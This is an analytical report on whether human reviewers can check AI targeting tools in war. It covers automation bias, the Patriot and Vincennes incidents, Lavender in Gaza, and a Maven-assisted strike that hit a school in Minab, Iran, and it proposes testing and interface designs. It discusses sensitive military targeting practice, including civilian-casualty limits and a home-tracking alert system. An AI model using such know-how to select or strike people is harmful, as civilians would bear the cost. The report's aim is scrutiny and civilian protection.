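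Such mistakes were likely because friendly flights far outnumbered missile attacks. In the first 30 days of combat, Patriot batteries faced nine ballistic missile attacks, while friendly aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. A system that mistook only one friendly flight in a thousand for a missile would raise 41 false alarms alongside nine real ones.

The Army's habits made Patriot crews less likely to question an alarm. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note that official guidance made automatic engagement the default, that crews trained through rote drills, and that operators had come to trust the Patriot after its success in the 1991 Gulf War. In some of the 2003 incidents, the system was set to require human confirmation, and an operator confirmed the wrong target. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot for decades, concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained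 crew is in effect fully automated.

After the Tornado's loss, the Army introduced measures meant to put people firmly in control. A Patriot then shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Breaking Defense reports 11 Patriot launches in the campaign, two of which destroyed allied aircraft.

Automation bias is only part of the explanation. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Military Aircraft Accident Summary* lists the missile criteria, the rules of engagement, the identification procedures and crew training among the contributory factors. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) blames military accidents more on the distance between software developers and users. In an earlier Patriot failure, the system tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran without a restart, a fault crews could not have fixed by watching the screen more closely. Specialists knew about the fault and had written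 a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long.

### What the Vincennes crew had in front of them

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Researchers often pair this case with the Patriot accidents. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew did not seem to recognise the information. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin go further, saying the crew rejected this output.

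The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that the crew of the USS Vincennes had misinterpreted Aegis data on the plane's altitude, speed and bearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. The airliner was climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the crew believed it was descending towards them at the speed of a fighter.

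Aegis displayed correct measurements from which a calm observer could have worked out that the plane was probably civilian, though it did not label the plane an airliner. According to Snopes, the ship's consoles recorded a Mode III identification signal, which both military and civilian aircraft use, while crew members remembered seeing the military Mode II. The crew misread or misremembered the measurements in the middle of a battle, a year after an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship in the Gulf.

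The *Vincennes* is therefore a better example of people fitting data to a threat they already expect than of algorithm aversion, because there was no machine verdict for the crew to reject. That is worrying in a different way, because the usual remedy for automation bias is to give people independent data and let them judge, and the *Vincennes* crew had that data. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci responded with plans to change the displays and to test operators psychologically, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

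Accidents show that trained people can approve a fatal mistake, whether the machine is wrong or its data are right. But accidents aren't enough to estimate how often crews fail, because nobody holds a public inquiry when an operator checks again and holds fire.

### How much protection does a reviewer add?

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. She notes that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer does better without them. Together with the meta-analyses, this example might suggest that a sufficiently good targeting system would also do better without a reviewer.

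That conclusion doesn't follow, because most experiments count every wrong answer equally, and errors about attacks are not equally serious. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 strikes, of which 50 are unlawful. A mediocre reviewer refuses 30 of the unlawful strikes and mistakenly refuses 95 of the 950 lawful ones. The share of correct decisions falls from 95% to 88.5%, which the usual measure treats as a worse result, but the number of unlawful strikes falls from 50 to 20. The force must delay, re-examine or give up 95 lawful strikes, but for a planned attack on a warehouse, the reduction in unlawful strikes will often justify that.

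The balance is different in air defence, where a wrong refusal can also kill. The captain of the *Vincennes* thought he had to shoot down an Iranian fighter to protect his crew. A Patriot operator who hesitates over a real missile may not get another chance to stop it. A rule of refusing when in doubt therefore suits deliberate attacks much better than last-minute defence.

The result in the example depends on the reviewer catching 30 of the 50 unlawful strikes. If the reviewer caught only three, 47 would go ahead with human approval. The cadets' low error rate gives some hope that people can catch errors when they can check the advice against a clear image, but the published trials of military planning tools do not report a catch rate. An armed force won't know how much of a safeguard its reviewers are until it has measured the catch rate for its own staff, with the system and workload they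 will have.

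## What has happened where these systems were used in war?

No armed force is known to have published how often its reviewers catch errors in wartime. The public record comes mostly from officers who spoke to journalists anonymously, from official statements, and from outsiders who counted the dead. It contains more information about the orders staff received than about why a particular strike went wrong.

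### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

In the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, Israel's military used at least two systems that recommend targets. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures, while Lavender recommends people. The journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender in *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They told him that Lavender learned from data on known fighters and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be in the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak it marked about 37,000 people. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted staff when a marked man entered his family home.

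The Israeli military said in 2023 that Gospel's recommendations were meant to match an identification made by a person. Abraham's sources said Lavender's output received much less scrutiny. Early in the war, staff checked several hundred names from the list by hand and found that about 90% were linked to Hamas. The army then let officers use the list without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man, and handled dozens a day.

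If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people had no link to Hamas. The officers said those flagged by mistake included police and civil defence workers, fighters' relatives, men who shared a fighter's name, and people who had been given a fighter's old phone. A reviewer who checks only the target's sex will catch the mistake if a woman has the phone, but not if a male cousin does. The 90% accuracy figure is also generous, because a link to Hamas does not by itself make someone a lawful target.

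The sources also said that in the first weeks the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander.

The Israeli military denied most of this. It said it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said analysts must independently verify each target and officers assess proportionality for each strike. Part of the disagreement is over what to call the software, because a program that cross-references intelligence can also produce a score. The rest is over what officers did with the output, which outsiders can't settle without the target files and approval logs that Israel has not released. The six officers may also have seen only part of the operation.

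### How much did Israel's rules matter?

Later reporting emphasises the orders more than the software. Patrick Kingsley, Natan Odenheimer and colleagues interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials for *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (New York Times, 2024). They found that within hours of Hamas's attack on 7 October, an order let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each put up to 20 civilians at risk. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers had often needed to conclude that a strike would hurt no civilians. They could sometimes risk five, and rarely ten or more. Officers also often estimated how many people were in a building from phone use across the neighbourhood, a crude method that could miss a crowded house. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its forces had followed the law.

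An order permitting 20 civilian deaths per strike would have allowed the same attacks if clerks had typed the target list by hand, which is a strong reason not to blame the software alone. But a permissive limit does much more damage when the list is long.

Suppose a force has 100 targets and a limit of five civilian deaths per target, so its rules allow at most 500 civilian deaths. If software makes the target list ten times longer, the maximum rises to 5,000. If commanders instead raise the limit to 20 per target, it rises to 2,000. If both happen, it rises to 20,000. There is no single correct way to say how much of that increase comes from the longer list and how much from the higher limit, because each multiplies the effect of the other. In Gaza, commanders controlled both the limit and the length of the list. Abraham's sources said that the score a person needed to count as a target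 had no fixed value, and that lowering it added names.

### Maven before the war with Iran

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that grew out of the video-analysis programme Project Maven. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how it combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence so that staff can plan a strike in a single program. It can suggest targets, help rank them, and compare the fuel and munitions needed. Large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, scan and summarise documents for it.

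People normally check a target chosen in advance several times before it is attacked. US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, keeps target lists that American personnel have compiled over decades, and military lawyers examine them. According to Albergotti, reviewers usually look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before an attack. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images for changes.

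The best-known claim about Maven's efficiency comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She found that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in a series of exercises, matched the output of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell with about 20 people. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000 and was regarded as the most efficient in American history. The result is impressive, but it measures how much work the staff completed, not how many bad targets they caught. Some of the roughly 1,980 additional people in 2003 would have been moving data between systems, which software does better, and others would have been checking the data, but the headcount doesn't show how many did each.

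Maven was also less accurate than human analysts in Pentagon data published in 2024. According to Air Force Times, which cites the data, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and the analysts 84%. Maven's rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Later versions may be much better.

On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three Americans in Jordan. US Central Command's chief technology officer later said that computer vision from Project Maven had helped identify the targets. According to Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, this was the first time the US military had publicly linked the software to particular strikes. The Iraqi government said the attack had also hit civilian sites.

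### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI tools were helping leaders decide faster than the enemy could react.

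A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but each could have been reviewed for longer, because many people can work at once and much of the list was years old. An hour of fresh checking per target would have taken 1,000 hours, or 125 people each working one eight-hour shift. A military the size of America's could manage that if its commanders planned for it. The pace therefore doesn't prove that the checking was inadequate, but it does mean that any checking had to be organised well before the first day.

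Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence. He also argued that leaders had mistaken the speed and scale of strikes for progress towards victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers.

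The Pentagon has not published how many of the 13,000 targets Maven proposed, how many it only displayed, or how many of its proposals people rejected. Without those numbers, "with the help of Maven" could mean anything from showing a map on a screen to generating the target list.

### The school in Minab

The deadliest reported strike of the war came on its first morning, in the southern city of Minab. The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, in a building that had once been part of the base. The New York Times (2026) examined satellite images and found that a fence had separated the two between 2013 and 2016. The images also show that the building no longer had watchtowers and had three new public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls.

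The day was clear, and classes had begun. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that school staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran at about 9:40 and phoned parents to fetch their children. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts the strike at around 10:45. Some of the children were still waiting to be collected when it happened.

Counts of the dead have converged. Iranian officials first reported at least 175 deaths, and Iranian state media later gave 168 children and 14 adults. Airwars researchers identified 157 people after months of checking names, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and put the total between 157 and 168, the Associated Press reports. A United Nations fact-finding mission also counted 157 dead, including 123 children. It concluded that two American cruise missiles had hit the school and that there were reasonable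 grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

There is little doubt that the United States carried out the strike. Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, according to ProPublica, and the United States is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks. American investigators had reached the same preliminary finding by 11 March, according to The New York Times. President Trump first blamed Iran. In late June he still said "I don't think it was us", although he later accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might explain the strike.

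#### How the school stayed on the target list

The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies much of the American military's target data, had sent Central Command a record that labelled the building as a military target. Officers there used that record to set the missiles' coordinates. The label was roughly ten or more years out of date.

Parts of the American government had better information. One analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, a US official told Associated Press, but this never reached the people who developed the targets. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, attributes this to systems that were not connected. A separate surveillance tool had also detected the changes to the site, but its findings did not reach the target database, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly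 Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that, according to CNN's sources, senior officers bypassed alerts that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date and approved the strikes anyway. Two of the sources said the officers did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The alerts, which were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, seem to have indicated that a record was old, but not that the building was a school.

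The bad record existed before Maven was involved. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had recommended the site for the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. According to EconoTimes's summary of Bloomberg's investigation, Maven had cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

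Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its model, Claude. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in this strike, The Next Web reported that month.

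#### An inquiry without a published result

The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a report in April. Central Command then kept the report for further examination. Its staff had finished the first two stages of damage assessment within a week of the strike. But according to Cohen, by early July nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. A US official said the separate inquiry was meant to replace that stage, but another source said both could have gone ahead at the same time.

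Meanwhile, Central Command let only a handful of officers see the interviews with those involved, so commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from them. In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the findings until after the elections of 3 November. According to O'Connor, the Pentagon had still not published them by 26 November. By contrast, after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility and explained what had happened in less than a month.

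### Bad data, poor review or machine error?

Bad data is the best-supported cause of the Minab strike. Officials gave several news organisations the same account of the outdated label, and anyone can compare the satellite images. Calling this "bad intelligence" is slightly misleading, because the United States had the correct information but failed to add it to the record with the outdated label. The correct information was also easy to find outside the government. Just Security notes that the school had been online for years, and Albergotti notes that it appeared in Iranian business listings.

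The evidence of poor human review is nearly as strong. According to The New York Times, intelligence officers are expected to check old Defense Intelligence Agency data against newer images. Looking at a recent image of the painted sports field should at least have raised doubt, and the law requires an attacker in doubt to presume that a school is not in military use. Bypassing the alerts removed the step most likely to make someone check a recent image.

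Cuts to specialist staff may have contributed. Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026). Wes Bryant, who used to work at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, told the Associated Press that cuts there had stopped its work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. Whether a full team would have saved this school is less certain. Ten people sharing 1,000 first-day targets would have had 100 each. That would have been manageable with months to prepare, but they might never have got to Minab if they had received the list that week.

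The case for machine error is the weakest of the three, at least in the narrow sense of software producing a wrong result from correct data. Nobody has published evidence that Maven misread an image of the school or generated a target with no basis in its data. According to Bloomberg, it repeated a record that was already false, so its 60% score for identifying objects does not explain the mistake.

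The software may still have been at fault in a broader sense. If Maven listed a ten-year-old record and a one-week-old one together with nothing to tell them apart, its designers left out something a reviewer needed. The public does not know what the screen showed. It is also unclear whether the platform that issued the alerts was part of Maven or a separate system, and therefore whether the people who saw the recommendation also saw the warning.

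Over-trust in Maven would fit the automation bias found in experiments, but the commanders' decision to bypass the alerts is a different kind of failure. To save time, they overrode computer warnings that the data were stale. Both accounts could be true, since an analyst might have trusted the recommendation while a general dismissed the warning.

Bloomberg's October account is mostly compatible with the March reports, which seemed to clear AI altogether. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti reported that humans were to blame. Those reports concerned the origin of the false label, which people had written long before the war. Bloomberg's sources were also explaining why the label was still uncorrected when the missiles were launched, and the staff's confidence in the software may well have been part of the reason.

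Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would probably have avoided this error, because it can compare satellite images and search public information far more thoroughly than a human staff. This is plausible, and a fair reply to anyone who wants to go back to paper. But according to CNN, a tool did detect the changes at Minab. More detection would not have helped unless someone had connected the tool to the target list and required commanders to address what it found.

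### Ukraine

Ukrainian forces use AI mainly to find targets in drone video and to keep a drone on its target when jamming cuts the radio link. According to Air Force Times, Ukrainian drone companies said that an operator makes the final decision to strike, because of the risk of hitting the wrong thing. One interviewee, Matviyuk, said that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

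This evidence shows how manufacturers say their products work, not what operators do under fire. The operator also has an easier task than Israeli officers had with Lavender, because live video can show a tank but not whether someone belongs to an armed group. But once the link is lost, the operator cannot call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the tank.

### What can these cases establish about cause?

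These cases show that including people in the process does not guarantee that anyone checks the target. The American procedure included lawyers, intelligence officers and commanders, yet the missiles still hit a school that an internet search would have found. If Abraham's sources are right, Israeli officers approved thousands of names based on one early sample. Both could have happened without a software malfunction.

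It is much harder to tell whether AI made these wars more or less deadly for civilians, because that depends on how the same forces would have fought without the software. They might have hit fewer targets, or the same targets with worse information. In Gaza, the new rules on civilian harm arrived together with the mass use of Lavender, so a comparison with earlier wars would mix the effects of the two. In Iran, the faster planning coincided with cuts to the staff who protect civilians. The wars also differed from earlier ones in their aims, their weapons and the enemy's location.

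Similar mistakes happened before these systems were used, so AI is not necessary for such a disaster. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, points to the American attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015, which killed at least 42 people, and to the Kabul strike of 2021. Minab even more closely resembles the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the embassy for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. But AI can still make such errors more frequent, just as mobile phones cause car crashes even though people crashed cars before phones existed.

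A single strike is also weak evidence of an error rate. One school among the first 1,000 targets could be the only serious mistake that day or just the one that outsiders could document. Iran shut down the internet and kept most foreign journalists out, so a house bombed by mistake in a village might never have been reported. Press attention also skews the evidence in the other direction, because reporters look hardest for a role for AI in the strikes that kill the most children.

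The armed forces hold most of the records that would reduce the uncertainty. For Minab, these include the version of the target record that each officer saw, the time of each alert, the name of whoever dismissed it, and Maven's recommendation as it appeared on the screen. The number of other first-day targets that carried the same alert would be just as helpful. If officers dismissed it for 20 targets and one was a school, they recklessly disregarded a useful warning. If it appeared on nearly every target in Iran, officers could not have used it to decide which ones to check first, and the more serious failure would be that nobody had updated the database for years.

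To answer the wider question, investigators would need the outcomes of a random sample of strikes, including those that nobody complained about, and a record of what the software contributed to each. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a human or a machine decides. He argued that a force cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse if it does not assess its strikes.

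## How can systems be designed, tested and reviewed so that people can check them?

The label on the school in Minab was outdated. If a screen had shown the label's date next to a recent image, an officer would have had a reason to stop. Designers, testers and lawyers settle many such details before a system enters service.

The ICRC's 2025 submission to the United Nations includes preliminary recommendations on decision-support systems, seven of which cover this stage.

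| Recommendation | What the ICRC asks for | A failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Interfaces | Coherent information in manageable amounts, the age and weight of the data, and a way to challenge the output | An officer sees "rocket store, 85%" but not that the record is ten years old |
| 3. Datasets | Reliable, validated data that represent the area, including where civilians are and how they move | A casualty estimate leaves out bakers who start work before opening time |
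| 4. Bias | Measures against gender, racial, ethnic, disability and similar bias | A program mistakes a religious gathering for a command post |
| 5. Testing | Tests with realistic civilian activity, enemy deception and likely user behaviour | A model does well alone, but its users approve its mistakes |
| 6. Re-testing | New tests after a change of use, a modification or poor results in the field | Staff choose targets with software that was tested only for sorting video |
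| 7. Legal review | Review of systems involved in the use of weapons, taking automation bias into account | Lawyers review the bomb but not the software that proposed the building |
| 8. Civilian protection | Tools and data designed specifically to protect civilians | Staff have a detailed map of the enemy and a poor one of the town |

A program that looks for temporary command centres may mistake a religious gathering for one if its training data include too little about local customs. This example comes from a 2025 post on the ICRC's blog introducing *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a report by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The report found that bias can make software treat civilians as threats or miss them altogether.

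The recommendations set no thresholds, such as how many errors users must catch or how old a record may be. Recommendation 2 also asks for screens that show evidence without overwhelming the people reading them, but the more evidence a screen shows, the more easily it overwhelms them.

### A screen built for checking

For the warehouse with the bakery, a screen that gives the officer something to check might show this:

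- **Observed:** Eleven trucks stopped here over five nights, most recently last night (five video clips). Men carried long crates inside on the third night (one clip, partly hidden by a tree).
- **Inferred:** The trucks are military (recognition program, 85%). The crates hold rockets (nobody has seen inside one).
- **Sources:** Both reports linking the trucks to a launch site come from the same phone intercept.
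- **Evidence against:** The bakery receives flour through the same yard. One truck left last night with crates on board.
- **Missing:** Nobody has established when the bakers start work. The latest image of the back of the building is four days old.

Each line of the file should link to the original clip or report and show its date. Separating observations from inferences helps prevent a program's guess that a truck is military from being treated as fact later in the file. When several reports rely on the same source, listing that source stops the officer from counting one intercept twice.

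Software that looks for evidence that a building holds rockets will mostly find evidence that it does, so designers could add a separate search for evidence that it doesn't. Designers also have to decide in advance what a complete target file contains, because the program can report missing information only if the file has a field for it.

Warnings should identify the problem as precisely as possible. The alerts that American officers bypassed before the Iran war seem to have indicated only that records were old. A warning such as "Recorded as military; recent image shows a sports field" would have been harder to dismiss and would have appeared on far fewer targets.

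### When confidence scores and explanations help

Designers often add a confidence score or a written explanation to a system's advice. Most experiments on these features involve civilians doing unrelated tasks, but the results are mixed enough to show that neither is a dependable safeguard.

Showing people an AI's confidence score can help them make better decisions. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI partners, cites medical research in which AI assistance improved diagnoses more when it included a confidence score. But a score also affects people when the advice is wrong. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people rated their confidence in their own decisions on a seven-point scale. Their average rating was about 0.25 points higher when the AI expressed high rather than low certainty, but only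 0.14 points higher when its advice was right rather than wrong.

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes research in which people made more accurate decisions when the AI appeared more confident than it really was. This could happen if the AI is better at the task than its users and they trust it too little. In targeting, an inflated confidence score would also make people more likely to approve bad proposals. Showing the score with its test record would be safer: "In summer tests, 85 of 100 vehicles with this score were military trucks. Not tested in snow."

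Armed forces can also test whether their staff notice when an AI's confidence scores are unreliable. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's judgement of which colour was most common and its confidence score. Depending on the group, the scores were normal, too high, too low or reversed, and participants had to learn the pattern from experience.

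Written explanations often make people trust an answer more without helping them judge it. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants who saw only the AI's predictions relied more on the right ones than on the wrong ones. Adding a language model's explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones and did not improve average accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations raised confidence but not accuracy. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) reports experiments with 301 people in which longer explanations increased confidence in the AI's answers but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

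Other explanations did help. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, with no measurable drop in how often people overrode wrong advice. This was a gain of only two to four percentage points, and the lower end of the confidence interval was no effect. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate changes of answer by 12%. It also cites earlier work in which explanations helped when they showed where and why the AI might fail.

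The difference is probably because some explanations give people something to check, while others only give reasons to believe the answer. For example, "The traffic pattern is strongly consistent with rocket storage" makes the officer more confident, whereas "See clip three, 01:14, where the crates are two metres long" lets the officer look for another explanation. According to research cited in *AI Knows Best?* (2025), misleading visual cues often persuade people more than errors in text, so a red box around the wrong truck may mislead an officer more than a wrong sentence.

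*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that people overrode wrong AI advice less often when they received separate advice for each type of data, perhaps because several verdicts looked like independent confirmations. The warehouse screen should therefore show evidence from each source separately, without adding a new machine verdict to each piece.

Systems can also withhold the recommendation until officers have studied the evidence and recorded their own view. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites research showing that steps that force people to engage before deciding reduce over-reliance. But in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance*, each extra point of initial confidence was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting conflicting AI advice, so officers who commit to a view first may also reject more good advice. Rejecting good advice is less worrying when it leads officers to refuse a planned strike than when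 it leads them to dismiss a warning about civilians.

### Tools that look for civilians

Software can also help identify reasons not to attack, for example by recognising protective emblems or alerting troops to civilians nearby. For urban warfare, the ICRC recommends using public online sources to locate civilians and civilian buildings, and AI could help collect and summarise those sources. A program that checked every target against them could have flagged the school in Minab.

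Suppose a force has 1,000 targets, and striking 40 of them could endanger a nearby school, hospital or other protected site. A tool correctly flags 38 of the 40 and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, or 96 targets. Staff then have 134 warnings to examine. At half an hour each, that takes 67 hours, or a little more than one eight-hour shift for eight people. This is a modest amount of work to find 38 dangerous cases, so designers can accept many more false alarms in this tool than in one that proposes targets.

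Two dangerous targets still have no warning. If the screen shows a green "no protected sites" label for them, the tool may make them look safer than they would without it. The label "No match in records updated on 3 March" is more accurate and reminds the officer that a clinic may have opened since then.

A military can also use the same data to attack people. A map of where families sleep could help a planner avoid striking their homes, but Israel reportedly used a system called "Where's Daddy?" to alert staff when a man marked as a target went home. Designers can reduce this risk by storing the number of people in each building but not their names, and by keeping the data separate from programs that propose targets.

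### Testing the officer and the software together

More accurate software can lead to more bad strikes if its mistakes are harder for officers to notice. Suppose systems A and B each propose 1,000 strikes. A makes 50 mistakes and B makes 100, so a test of the software alone would favour A. But A's mistakes are subtle and officers notice only one in ten, so 45 go ahead. B's screen makes its mistakes easier to see and officers notice seven in ten, so 30 go ahead.

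To compare the systems, a force needs to know which proposals are wrong. It can take old target files that specialists have checked thoroughly and plant errors in some of them. The errors could include an outdated building label, a phone assigned to the wrong man, a bakery left out of the file, or a summary that shortens "might be rockets" to "rockets". Officers should be able to spot some errors on the screen and others only by checking the original report. Judgements about proportionality can't be marked against known correct answers, but the trial can test whether officers notice a change in the facts, such as 20 people now living in the cellar.

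The trial should use the officers who will do the work and copy their night shifts, interruptions and number of proposals. Organisers should choose at random which cases contain wrong advice, as in the aircraft experiment by Kahn and colleagues. They should also assign officers at random to different screens and have some work without the software. Organisers should record each decision as an approval, a refusal or a request for more information. *CRiDiT* (2026), a trial of a system for tracking trust in AI, similarly let its 15 participants accept, reject or further query an output.

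The trial needs to be fairly large. If officers catch about half the errors, organisers need roughly 96 planted errors to estimate the rate to within ten percentage points. If 2% of proposals contain planted errors, the trial needs 4,800 proposals, or 120 shifts of 40 proposals each. Twenty officers could do this in six shifts each, although the estimate would be somewhat less precise because decisions by the same officer tend to be similar. Planting errors in 10% of proposals would cut the work to 24 shifts, but officers who keep finding errors stay more alert than they would in normal use.

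The results should include errors caught, sound proposals refused and time taken. Suppose officers using a simple verdict screen catch 38 of the 96 errors, refuse 94 of the 4,704 sound proposals and take 25 seconds per case. A similar group using the more detailed screen catches 67 errors but refuses 235 sound proposals and takes three minutes per case. The second group stops 29 more bad strikes but delays or loses 141 more sound ones, about five for each extra error caught. It also takes two hours to review 40 cases, instead of 17 minutes. That seems worthwhile for planned attacks on buildings, but a three-minute check could be useless to an air defence crew.

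Organisers should also report the catch rate for each type of error. An overall rate of 70% could mean that officers caught every wrong coordinate but almost no missing bakeries.

### Can a trial stand in for war?

Assaad and Dorsey argue that simulations cannot fully reproduce the changing conditions of battle. The ICRC adds that training data can quickly lose value once fighting begins, because each side tries to surprise the other. Officers in a trial also know that nobody will die if they make a mistake, and they probably suspect that someone has planted errors.

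These are good reasons to doubt that an arrangement that passes a trial will work in war. A trial is better at ruling out bad arrangements, because officers who miss most planted errors in a quiet building are unlikely to catch more of them when tired and under attack.

Testers can also make the trial harder by having one team play the enemy, swapping phones and building decoy launchers from plywood, while another moves the simulated civilians into schools and cellars. Before a force relies on a system, it can run the software alongside real operations without showing its proposals to the people choosing targets. It can then compare those proposals with what investigators later establish. This would test the software on current data, but not how officers respond to its proposals.

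The ICRC wants developers to record the limits of their tests and tell users about them, including when they have tested a system only in simulation.

### Does article 36 cover decision support?

Article 36 of Protocol I requires states to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare that they study, develop, acquire or adopt. They must determine whether its use would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The article does not define "means" of warfare, so it is unclear how much decision-support software it covers.

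*Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) adopts a common definition under which equipment that is not itself a weapon needs review if it directly affects a force's ability to attack. Under this definition, Gospel and Lavender need review because they help people identify targets, even though humans make the final decision. Software that only maps terrain or helps an aircraft navigate does not need review.

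Trabucco and Larsen find no global consensus on the question. They describe four criteria proposed by the researcher Klaudia Klonowska: whether a system could make it harder to comply with international humanitarian law, whether it is integral to military decisions, whether it provides intelligence that commanders can act on, and whether it is meant to contribute to harm on the battlefield. A program that puts the warehouse on a target list meets all four, and one that orders spare parts probably meets none.

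Trabucco and Larsen reply that the testing a force does when it buys a system can address many of Klonowska's concerns without a formal weapons review. That is true if the testing takes place and covers legal questions, but Assaad and Dorsey say that armed forces and companies have often sidelined such testing to get systems into use faster. A legal review gives a lawyer a formal opportunity to object.

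According to Buchan, the United States, which has not ratified Protocol I, requires review of weapons and weapon systems but not of means of warfare in general. A stand-alone targeting program could fall outside that requirement. The ICRC recommends reviewing all decision-support systems used in decisions on force, at least as good practice. This is the safer choice, because a program can affect who dies even if it is not legally classed as a means of warfare.

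### What a reviewer needs to know

Buchan says reviewers need not be technical experts, but they must understand how developers trained and tested a system, what it does and what effects to expect. Good test results are not enough, because if nobody can explain why a system distinguishes fighters from civilians so well, its success may be "more luck than judgement".

A reviewer can also approve a system with conditions. One of Buchan's examples is a driverless vehicle with a machine gun that identifies people accurately at low speed in good weather but poorly at high speed on rough ground. The reviewer could write these limits into the operating procedures. A reviewer could approve the warehouse software for detecting trucks, forbid its use for deciding who belongs to an armed group, and require a person to check the bakery's working hours before using the software's casualty estimate.

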